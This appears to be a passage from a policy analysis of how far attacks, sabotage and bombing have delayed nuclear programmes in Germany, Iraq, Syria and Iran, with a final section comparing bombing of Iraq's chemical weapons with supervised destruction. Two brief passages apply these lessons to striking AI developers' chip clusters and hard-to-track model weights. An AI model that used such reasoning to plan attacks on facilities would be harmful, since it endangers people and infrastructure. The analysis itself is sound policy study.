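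Before the attacks, Germany had excellent physicists but no working reactor, and its leaders had decided in 1942 against an industrial effort to build a bomb. After the attacks, its scientists kept experimenting with their remaining heavy water. Their last reactor, in early 1945, held about 1.5 tonnes of it and never reached a self-sustaining chain reaction. The attacks may well have prevented Germany from building a working reactor.

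The attacks on Norway's heavy-water plant and its output probably did not stop Germany from getting a bomb. Even with a working reactor, Germany would have had to run it long enough to make plutonium, build a plant to separate the plutonium, and design a weapon, all before it surrendered in May 1945. The United States needed well over 100,000 workers for its own programme. The Allies had good reason to attack because they could not be sure how little Germany was doing. But the case is weak evidence that destroying a plant stops a determined project.

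### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but many people later saw it as the model of a successful preventive attack.

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) gives several examples of favourable judgments of the raid. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by as much as 15 years. Dick Cheney, the American defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, personally thanked the pilots. Kenneth Pollack, formerly of the US National Security Council, argued that a limited delay had been enough, because it left Saddam Hussein without a bomb when the Gulf War began,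 and the sanctions and inspections after the war kept him from ever building one. In June 2025 Amos Yadlin, one of the pilots, went further and said that the mission "eliminated Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions", according to the Libertarian Institute's *Lessons Unlearned from Israel's Bombing of Iraq's Osirak Reactor* (2025).

Reiter, a political scientist, thinks the raid on Osirak did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear programme and may have sped it up. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and finds that the raid forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

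#### What the reactor could have made

Saddam wanted a bomb. In 1975, while still vice president, he publicly called the reactor purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". According to Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, he repeatedly told aides from 1978 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. He had asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight bombs a year, but France supplied a research reactor that used ordinary water and produced much less.

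Experts disagreed widely about how much less. The highest figure comes from Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued. The table gives the annual estimates that Reiter reports and the time Iraq would have needed, at each rate, to make five kilograms, which is enough for a bomb only if the design is very sophisticated.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
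|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7½ months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | About 10 weeks |

The CIA also thought that Iraq could raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year by surrounding the reactor's core with uranium, but would struggle to do so unnoticed. French technicians worked at the site continuously and reported daily. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have come every two to four weeks, and cameras would probably have monitored the reactor pool between visits. To make enough plutonium for one bomb, Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. The reactor would also have used more fuel than research required, and France could have stopped supplying the fuel.

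Former IAEA official Roger Richter and other critics expected inspections to fail. Iraq had already shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid, and could have made the cameras useless by ordering a wartime blackout. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site in 1980 and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

His reply depends on France caring more about stopping an Iraqi bomb than about keeping a customer. The IAEA's poor record later in the decade is evidence against his reply, since its inspectors visited Iraq regularly and missed the secret programme altogether. But that failure is weaker evidence about Osirak than it may seem, because inspectors in those years checked only what a state had declared, and Iraq had declared Osirak and its fuel.

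Iraq could also have used the reactor's fuel in a weapon. In 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 93%, which is pure enough for a bomb. France wanted to replace this fuel with a type enriched to only 7%, and after the raid it insisted on doing so for any rebuilt reactor. Reiter thinks France might have insisted even without the raid, but there is little evidence either way.

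#### Staff, money and method after the raid

Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the raid was "both directionless and disorganized". Two senior scientists were in prison, and the war with Iran was draining the country's money. In her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, she explains that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it ever acquired a larger, uninspected reactor.

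In September 1981 Saddam brought the imprisoned physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar back to work, telling him that Iraq needed something to deter Israel and must build it in secret. According to Reiter, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was in ruins while the secret work went on elsewhere. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their buildings.

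Iraq also switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. It worked on centrifuges, using technology from West Germany, and on electromagnetic separation, which uses powerful magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight. It mined uranium ore and imported more from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. The Duelfer Report, the official American account of Iraq's weapons programmes, likewise concludes that losing Osirak and failing to replace it pushed Iraq into secret enrichment. Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005) quotes the passage.

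The figures for staff and money are a much better measure of Saddam's effort than of his progress. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes a programme in which scientists spent whole days in meetings blaming one another for delays. In 1985 they promised Saddam a breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. In 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, and nobody wanted to tell him. The programme improved only after his son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, took over and began buying equipment abroad.

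By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge and planned to build 1,000. Jafar expected to have enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and David Albright, a former weapons inspector, later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two by 1995. Saddam had reasons besides the raid to fund the program. Iraq was at war with Iran until 1988, and it had feared an Israeli nuclear arsenal since the early 1970s.

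#### Iraq without the raid

Tamsett treats Iraq's failure to build a bomb by 1991 as proof that the raid worked. He argues that it forced Iraq into enrichment, which proved extremely difficult and took up resources that might otherwise have gone into secret plutonium reactors. He also thinks the raid drew attention to Iraq and made foreign equipment harder to buy. History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* takes a more moderate position, arguing that the strike devastated the programme but hardened Saddam's desire for a bomb.

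Reiter replies that Osirak would have yielded little plutonium before France cut off its fuel. Iraq did start planning a secret reactor in 1985, which was to use parts salvaged from Osirak, but the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Foreign firms kept selling Iraq sensitive equipment throughout the decade. In 1991 Iraqi scientists still had not solved several weapon design problems, including how to make the explosive lenses that compress the core and how to make a bomb small enough for a missile. They would have faced these problems with plutonium too, so Reiter concludes that Iraq would have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not bombed the reactor.

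This is his best argument, because it holds even if inspectors would have missed everything. Its weakness is that scientists who already had the plutonium for a bomb might have worked harder on the design.

It is harder to say whether Iraq would have started a secret programme without the raid. Reiter accepts that successful inspections might eventually have driven it to do so, but he thinks the raid brought the decision forward. The answer can determine whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or hastened it. Suppose the secret programme begun in 1981 would have produced a bomb in 1995 had there been no Gulf War. If, without the raid, Iraq would have begun the same programme in 1985 and taken just as long, it would have had a bomb in 1999, so the raid brought the bomb forward by four years. If Osirak would instead have given Iraq a bomb in 1986, the raid delayed it by nine years.

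The raid on the Osirak reactor probably did not prevent an Iraqi bomb in the 1980s. Estimates from American, French and Iraqi experts, whose interests differed, all imply that the reactor would have produced plutonium slowly, and producing it secretly would have been even harder.

The evidence that the raid brought a bomb closer is weaker, because it depends on what Saddam intended before June 1981. Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that Saddam had ordered a bomb as early as December 1979. If so, the raid led Iraq to expand an existing weapons effort. But several people who knew Hamza or his work call him unreliable, including Albright, who once wrote an article with him.

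Betts (2006), in *The Osirak Fallacy*, sees no evidence that the raid caused any delay. That claim is too strong if Braut-Hegghammer is right that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder route. But she still considers the "transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts the raid's most important consequence, in a passage quoted in *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to* (Carpenter and Grufman, 2011). Carpenter and Grufman also report her warning that Iraq was an unusual case and a poor basis for predicting the effects of an attack elsewhere.

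### Iraq in and after the 1991 war

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from the enriched uranium that the IAEA was monitoring. It had not succeeded when an American-led coalition began bombing in January 1991. The coalition hit numerous nuclear sites, including the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and badly damaged some of them. Many bombs missed, and some sites were not bombed because the planners did not know they existed. The target list at the start of the war contained two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than twenty.

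The inspectors had far more power than their predecessors. Under Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire, Iraq had to declare its nuclear facilities and let the IAEA remove or destroy anything usable for weapons. Sanctions would continue until it complied. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries taking away the huge magnets used for enrichment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. In September inspectors found weapon-design documents in a Baghdad building. Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give the documents back.

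The inspectors could compare documents with equipment, question scientists and return to a site as often as they liked, so each discovery helped them find the next. They demolished the main buildings of the weapon-design centre at Al Atheer, destroyed enrichment equipment, and had removed the last of the highly enriched uranium from Iraq by early 1994. Iraq still concealed its crash effort until August 1995, when Hussein Kamil fled to Jordan and Iraq expected him to reveal it.

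The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites twice more. The war had left Zaafaraniyah, a plant connected with electromagnetic enrichment, largely intact, and in January 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at it. Fuhrmann thinks the strike significantly curtailed Iraq's work on electromagnetic enrichment, though inspectors were already dismantling it. In December 1998 American and British forces attacked sites suspected of housing banned weapons, but apparently only one of these sites mattered to the nuclear programme. Inspectors left just before that attack and stayed away for almost four years. American investigators who searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion found no sign that it had seriously tried to restart the programme.

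Braut-Hegghammer believes Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. The war therefore probably prevented an Iraqi bomb, although the air strikes on nuclear sites were only a small part of the reason. Iraq's defeat forced it to admit inspectors, and sanctions made rebuilding difficult. An attacker that only bombed the same sites would have left much of the programme in working order.

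### Al Kibar

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor at Al Kibar in eastern Syria. North Korea had helped build it, and it had not begun operating. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush declined because he feared "severe blowback" from attacking a sovereign country without warning, but few leaders condemned Israel's attack.

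American officials believed that the reactor was almost ready and that Syria meant to use it to make plutonium for weapons. But they had found no plant for separating the plutonium, so Syria either lacked an essential part of a weapons programme or had hidden it. After the strike, Syria bulldozed the ruins and denied that there had been a reactor. Inspectors who visited in 2008 found traces of uranium. Nobody has found evidence that Syria tried to build another reactor.

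Without the strike, Syria would probably have started the reactor within about a year, although a bomb would have taken longer. The civil war that began in 2011 might have ended the project anyway, or might have left a working reactor in an area that the Islamic State group seized in 2014. Ramberg thinks an attack can end a country's nuclear ambitions if the country lacks the scientists to rebuild, and he uses Al Kibar as his example. It is the strongest evidence that a single air strike can work. The project also depended on foreign help, and the strike exposed the country providing it.

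### The cross-case studies

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (2009; journal version 2010), is a statistical study of all known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Attacks were more likely when the two states had a history of violent conflict and when the target country's government was highly autocratic. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers.

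In 2020 another team reran the analysis in Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) with the original data and code and got the same result for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation but does not test the researchers' judgement about which cases count as serious consideration. Any list of such cases also omits plans that stayed secret.

In 2011 the two authors examined the effects of 16 attacks made between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime strikes caused less delay, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important facilities were. The attacks that caused a delay came when the target was still far from building a bomb, and international law gives an attacker the least justification at that stage.

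The sixteen attacks provide fewer than sixteen independent tests because several hit the same plant, as in Norway and at Bushehr, an unfinished Iranian power station that Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, count only two peacetime strikes, Osirak and Al Kibar. The more encouraging finding therefore depends on two cases, and scholars still disagree about one of them.

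### Why the attacked programmes are not a fair sample

In a simple comparison, bombing looks very effective. The United States considered attacking nuclear facilities in China in the early 1960s and in North Korea in 1994. India considered attacking Pakistan's in the 1980s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking South Africa's in the 1970s. None of these attacks took place, and all four target countries later built nuclear weapons. The nuclear programs of Germany, Iraq and Syria were attacked, and none of those countries built nuclear weapons.

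But governments choose their targets. They are more likely to strike when they expect to succeed without severe consequences, which favours targets that would be easy to set back. Iraq and Syria each had one main facility when Israel attacked, and neither was close to a bomb. American officials held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. The statistical study found little sign that such fears deter attackers in general, but they clearly mattered in these two cases. Some of the attacked programmes might also have failed without being attacked. Libya, whose nuclear facilities were never bombed, spent three decades and enormous sums on its programme without getting near a bomb.

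Attackers' fear of particular governments may bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Israel attacked Iraq and Syria, which had fought it in several wars, but not Algeria, which may also have wanted a bomb but had no comparable history of war with Israel. If attackers choose the governments they consider most dangerous, they may also be choosing those most likely to continue their programmes after an attack, which would make bombing look less effective than it is. Nobody knows which of the two biases is larger, so comparing attacked programmes with the rest cannot show how much delay an attack causes. Detailed histories of single programmes are better evidence, although they also require a guess about what would have happened without an attack.

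### When attacks worked better

Attacks set a nuclear programme back more when it depended on one site that the country could not replace. Al Kibar was such a site, since Syria had no other known way to make bomb material. Osirak was Iraq's most important facility, but after losing the reactor Iraq could still turn to enrichment to make a bomb. Vemork was Germany's only source of heavy water, yet the Allies needed several attacks to stop the supply.

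Dependence on foreign suppliers also helped the attacker. Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that a strike can make suppliers less willing to help, as when France refused to keep helping Iraq after 1981. France's refusal was only partly effective, because Iraq found other sellers for its secret programme. Cutting off supplies is more effective when a country depends on one particular partner.

Domestic skill mattered at least as much. Syria could not easily have built another reactor without North Korea, while Iraq had enough scientists to begin again with a different method, although the regime managed them badly. In her Belfer Center brief, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country starting out may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster, and its leaders have more invested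 in continuing, so an attack might even hasten a bomb. For countries in between, an attack could set the programme back or speed it up. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to test it properly.

By this pattern, a leading AI developer with its own researchers and chips in several places would be a poor target. A developer with few experts and a single cluster of imported chips would be more like Syria. Braut-Hegghammer adds that the effects of even a successful strike may not last unless someone addresses the fears that made the country want the weapon. Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted in 2012 that bombing would set Iran back for long, because Iran had many sites, perhaps some secret ones, and enough experts of its own to rebuild them.

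## Iran's nuclear programme after sabotage and bombing

Iran's opponents have attacked its nuclear programme with malware, explosives and two bombing campaigns since 2009. No other nuclear programme has been attacked as many times, so its history is the best evidence of what repeated disruption achieves.

Iran enriches uranium in centrifuges, and its largest plant is at Natanz. Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003.

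### Stuxnet

In 2010 computer security companies discovered Stuxnet, malware that broke centrifuges at Natanz while showing their operators normal readings. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) attributes it mainly to the United States and Israel. By this account, Israel was pressing for an air strike, and President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to both bombing and relying on talks.

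Warrick reported in *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* that IAEA cameras at the plant filmed workers removing crates of broken machines between late 2009 and spring 2010, then bringing in hundreds of new ones. European diplomats put the loss at 900 to 1,000 centrifuges. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) also estimated about 1,000 in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, or 11.5% of the peak of 8,692. Up to a tenth of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, so the attack added roughly one year's worth of ordinary breakage.

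Iran's output of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations, rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010, when many of its centrifuges were breaking. It stayed higher in the following months.

Analysts disagree about whether this means Stuxnet failed. Albright's institute concluded that it had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not delayed the growth of the uranium stockpile. Albright and colleagues point out that Natanz was producing far less than its centrifuges were designed to, so output might have risen faster without the attack. Replacing the damaged centrifuges also used up special metals that Iran had trouble buying.

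Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, considers the evidence that Stuxnet did damage circumstantial and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran. One reason, summarised in Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), is that the attack exposed weaknesses Iran might otherwise have missed. Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched to higher levels after Stuxnet was discovered, but it had other reasons to do both.

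Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Stuxnet could still have caused a modest delay, because nobody knows how large the stockpile would have been without it, but a delay of years is hard to reconcile with that growth. Any larger benefit was probably political. Stuxnet may have helped persuade Israel not to bomb Iran at the time, though nobody can show that Israel would otherwise have done so.

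### Explosions at Natanz

In July 2020 an explosion and fire destroyed about three-quarters of a new plant at Natanz for assembling centrifuges. The following April, saboteurs damaged centrifuges in the enrichment plant itself. Iran blamed Israel, and American and Israeli sources told reporters that Israel was responsible.

News reports said the second attack had set enrichment back nine months. In The Intercept's *Israel May Have Destroyed Iranian Centrifuges Simply by Cutting Power* (2021), Olli Heinonen, a former senior IAEA official, said Iran could recover in six months if it installed a newer model of centrifuge instead of repairing the old ones. He estimated that 1,500 of the newer machines could do the work of 6,000 old ones, so Iran would regain its earlier capacity with a more efficient plant.

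The attack came days after diplomats began talks in Vienna on reviving the 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran had limited its programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump had withdrawn the United States from the agreement in 2018. Two days after the attack, an Iranian official announced that Iran would respond by enriching uranium to 60%, up from a previous maximum of 20%. The announcement may also have been a bargaining move, and Iran might have taken the same step later without the sabotage.

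Uranium enriched to 60% has already had nearly all the enrichment that a bomb requires. In natural uranium, only seven of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. If none of those seven were lost during enrichment, a plant would have to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms to reach 60%, and only about four more to reach 90%, the usual level for weapons.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025 and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, striking enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. The fighting ended two days later.

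The attacks hit seven nuclear facilities and left 13 others unharmed. They destroyed one of Iran's three working enrichment plants and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Ynet's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock is 'long overdue', IAEA report says*. Iran International reported that Albright's institute found the attacks had also severely damaged Iran's ability to make centrifuges and the uranium gas that goes into them. The attacks did much more damage than any of the earlier sabotage.

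President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. Officials' estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years.

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | "Maybe a few months" | Setback to the programme |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | "A matter of months" | Time until Iran could resume enrichment |
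| Pentagon, 2 July 2025 | One to two years, probably nearer two | Setback to the programme |
| Tulsi Gabbard, US Director of National Intelligence | "Years" | Time to rebuild the three sites |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director | "Years" | Time to overcome the damage, especially the loss of a plant for making uranium metal |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | "Many years" | Setback to Iran's ability to build nuclear weapons |

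*Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) collects most of these estimates. Ratcliffe's estimate comes from Al-Monitor (2025), and the Pentagon's preference for the two-year figure comes from The Hill's *Pentagon says Iran nuclear program set back 1 to 2 years*.

Some of the estimates are compatible, because Iran could have restarted a few centrifuges within months and still needed years to rebuild all three sites. But the Defense Intelligence Agency and its parent department, the Pentagon, both assessed the whole programme and reached different estimates. The agency's analysts had only a few days and, as Just Security notes, had low confidence in their conclusion. The longer estimates came from officials of the two governments that carried out the attacks, and those officials had an interest in claiming success.

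According to *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a quick recovery would require Iran to restart its surviving centrifuges, build more, open an undeclared plant and use the uranium it had already enriched. The analysis concludes that a lot would have to go right for Iran, but that a quick recovery could not be ruled out if there were no more air strikes.

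The officials' estimates all measure how long Iran would need to recover what it had lost, not how much later it would finish a bomb. Davenport points out that neither Israel nor the United States presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to do so. If Iran had made no such decision, there was no completion date to postpone.

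### The uranium that survived

When the bombing began, Iran had about 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA based this figure on Iran's own declarations, inspections up to the day before the attack, and the plants' past production. About 42 kilograms would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment, according to the Tribune Chronicle (2025), so Iran had enough for ten bombs. It also had 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels.

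Nobody outside Iran knows exactly what happened to this material. Iran had told the IAEA that it would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. In September 2025, Albright's Institute for Science and International Security saw no sign that Iran had moved any of it away from Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, but could not tell where within those sites it was. In March 2026, Grossi said the agency believed that a significant part of the 60% uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Three months later he spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still where it had been before the war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

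American officials gave different accounts of what they had tried to do to Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Vice President JD Vance admitted the United States did not know whether the strikes had destroyed it, and said the goal had been to bury it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that the uranium's location hardly mattered, because Iran had lost the plant it would need to turn uranium gas into metal for a bomb. Losing the plant would delay a bomb only until Iran built another, and without inspections it might do so unnoticed.

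Inspectors had visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily before the attack. The IAEA withdrew them for safety reasons, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement reached in Cairo in September 2025 let inspectors return to some undamaged facilities, but not to the bombed ones. Iran stopped implementing the agreement after the UN restored sanctions later that month, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

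The attack also prevented inspection of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* that seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or condition.

The best argument for the strikes is that they probably stopped Iran from adding to its stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. The stockpile had grown by 32.3 kilograms between 17 May and 13 June 2025, or about 1.2 kilograms a day. At that rate Iran would have made about 620 kilograms more by mid-November 2026, enough for another 14 bombs. Preventing this would be an achievement, but Iran already had enough for ten bombs. The IAEA also cannot confirm that enrichment has stopped, because it no longer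 has inspectors at the plants.

### The second attack

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended, Israel and the United States attacked again. Trump justified the new war by saying Iran posed an imminent nuclear threat. Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) contrasts this with his administration's earlier claim that it had obliterated Iran's main nuclear facilities.

If the Pentagon had been right about a two-year setback, Iran should still have been far from recovering in 2026. Officials may have overestimated the damage in 2025 or exaggerated the danger in 2026. They may also have feared the surviving uranium more than the damaged plants, in which case both claims were partly true but exaggerated. All three explanations suggest that the governments that carried out the first attack did not consider the problem solved.

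The second war seems to have done less new damage to the nuclear sites than the first. During the fighting, Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported one strike on Natanz and at least three near the Bushehr nuclear power station, but this Iranian account covers only part of the war. After three months of war, the IAEA's overall assessment of the programme had not changed much, according to Shafaq News. But the agency had no access to the bombed sites, so its assessment reflects its lack of information more than the extent of the damage.

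The heaviest fighting ended in April without a settlement. Grossi told American media that only a nuclear war could destroy Iran's nuclear capability. He had an interest in saying so, since his agency would benefit from a return to inspections. But by then the United States and Israel had bombed Iran twice and still could not say where its enriched uranium was.

### Where things stood in late 2026

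In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA repeated that it could not verify the location or condition of any of the enriched uranium. The agency also could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. This lack of information is not evidence that Iran has started making a bomb.

Little is known about any rebuilding either. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports little evidence of how much nuclear activity is under way. Satellite images show vehicles near the Isfahan tunnels, but they could be there to guard the uranium, move it or repair the site. The US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that American intelligence also has large gaps.

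Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station twice in the three months before the report, but Iran kept them out of the bombed sites. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any Council action, so the Council is unlikely to respond, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

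Iran says it cannot accept inspections while it is under threat of attack. Its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand access to bombed sites while it refused to condemn the bombing, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iranian diplomats also say an attacker could use inspectors' findings to choose targets. In Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*, Iran's ambassador contrasts the agency's silence with its members' condemnation of Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak.

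The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) calls these arguments excuses. It says that the NPT does not make inspections conditional on a political statement from the IAEA, and that openness is the best protection against attack. The legal point is sound, but the claim about openness is harder to defend because Israel and the United States bombed sites that the IAEA was inspecting regularly. Iran had not been fully open, however. The day before the first attack, the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed for years to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material.

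Iran remained a party to the NPT in early December 2026. Some members of parliament want to leave, and one senior member called withdrawal a "serious national demand" in November, according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), from Iranian state television. Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* describes a bill that was waiting for the speaker's approval before parliament could debate it. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran's policy was still not to build nuclear weapons, but that it might leave the treaty in response to threats. The treaty requires three months' notice, so withdrawal would give other governments more warning than a secret weapons programme inside the treaty would.

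Washington wants Iran to remove or dilute all of the uranium. Rezaei said Iran would not send any abroad, and Iran rejected Russia's suggestion that it take the material, as Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026) reports. Iran says it needs the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines. It also refuses to discuss its nuclear programme until the war formally ends, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*.

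### What the 2015 agreement had achieved

The 2015 agreement took effect in January 2016. Iran moved about 13,000 of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges into storage monitored by the IAEA, about 13 times as many as Stuxnet is thought to have broken. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium only with its oldest centrifuge model. Iran sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms, enriched to at most 3.67%.

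| Measure | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium | Inspectors' access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 1,000 broken, mostly replaced within months | Stockpile kept growing | Continued |
| Sabotage at Natanz, 2020–2021 | Six to nine months to recover from the second attack, by outside estimates | Iran began enriching to 60% | Continued, with restrictions |
| Strikes of June 2025 | One of three plants destroyed, two at least badly damaged | About nine tonnes unaccounted for | None at the bombed sites |
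| War of 2026 | Natanz hit again, damage unclear | Still unaccounted for | None at the bombed sites |
| Agreement of 2015, while it held | About 13,000 in monitored storage | About 11 tonnes sent abroad, the rest capped | Wider than before |

The American government estimated that these limits lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Some estimates of the delay caused by the attacks are at least as long as this gain of nine or ten months. But the delay from an attack shrinks as the owner rebuilds, while the delay from a limit lasts as long as the limit holds. Iran stayed about a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb for roughly three and a half years, and inspectors could verify this.

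The agreement also had serious weaknesses. It left Iran with working centrifuges and skilled staff, and many of its limits were due to expire after 10 or 15 years. It depended on continued government support, and began to fail when the United States withdrew and restored sanctions. Iran exceeded the limits from mid-2019 and later produced all of its uranium enriched to 60%. Supporters of bombing can fairly say that the agreement only postponed the problem, but by late 2026 the bombing had also only postponed it, and had led to inspectors losing access.

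Attacks and threats may have helped produce the agreement, since Iran negotiated under heavy sanctions and after Stuxnet, but the historical record can't show how much they mattered compared with the sanctions relief Iran expected. Force has been less useful for diplomacy since June 2025. Israel attacked shortly before a planned sixth round of talks between the United States and Iran, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said afterwards that the United States had betrayed diplomacy. In November 2026 he called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line".

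### A product that outlasts its factory

By the time of the June 2025 strikes, Iran's plants had already done most of the enrichment needed for bomb material. Destroying a centrifuge prevents future enrichment but does not undo the enrichment of uranium already at 60%. By contrast, Israel destroyed the reactors at Osirak and Al Kibar before either started up, so neither had produced any plutonium for Iraq or Syria to hide.

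The weights of a finished AI model are like Iran's uranium stockpile, and even harder to account for. Their owner would still need chips to run the model, just as Iran would need working centrifuges and a metal plant to turn its stockpile into bombs. An attacker who struck after training had finished would have to keep the owner from getting enough chips to use the model, which could mean attacking many more sites than the one where it was trained.

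## Chemical weapons: bombing compared with supervised destruction

Chemical weapons, like enriched uranium, can outlast the plant that made them. Coalition bombing destroyed part of Iraq's stockpile, and UN inspectors destroyed another part within a few years. The inspectors tried to account for every weapon, so Iraq allows an unusually direct comparison of the two methods.

### What bombs and inspectors destroyed in Iraq

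Iraq reported that it had produced 3,859 tonnes of chemical agents, mainly mustard, which blisters the skin and lungs, and the nerve agents tabun and sarin. It used most of them in the 1980s, largely against Iran. In January 1991 it still had about 128,000 munitions intended for chemical or biological weapons, most of them empty. After the Gulf War it had to surrender what was left to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM). The table uses figures from UNSCOM's *Status of the Verification of Iraq's Chemical Weapons Programme*. Precursors are the chemicals used to make agents.

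| | Iraq's holdings, January 1991 | Lost in the war, according to Iraq | Destroyed under UN supervision | Destroyed secretly by Iraq, according to Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filled munitions | 28,615 | 5,498 | 21,825 | 854 |
| Empty munitions | 99,326 | 36,500 | 18,223 | 28,808 |
| Agent in bulk storage | 412.5 tonnes | None | 411 tonnes | 1.5 tonnes |
| Main precursors | 3,915 tonnes | 823 tonnes | 2,610 tonnes | 242 tonnes |
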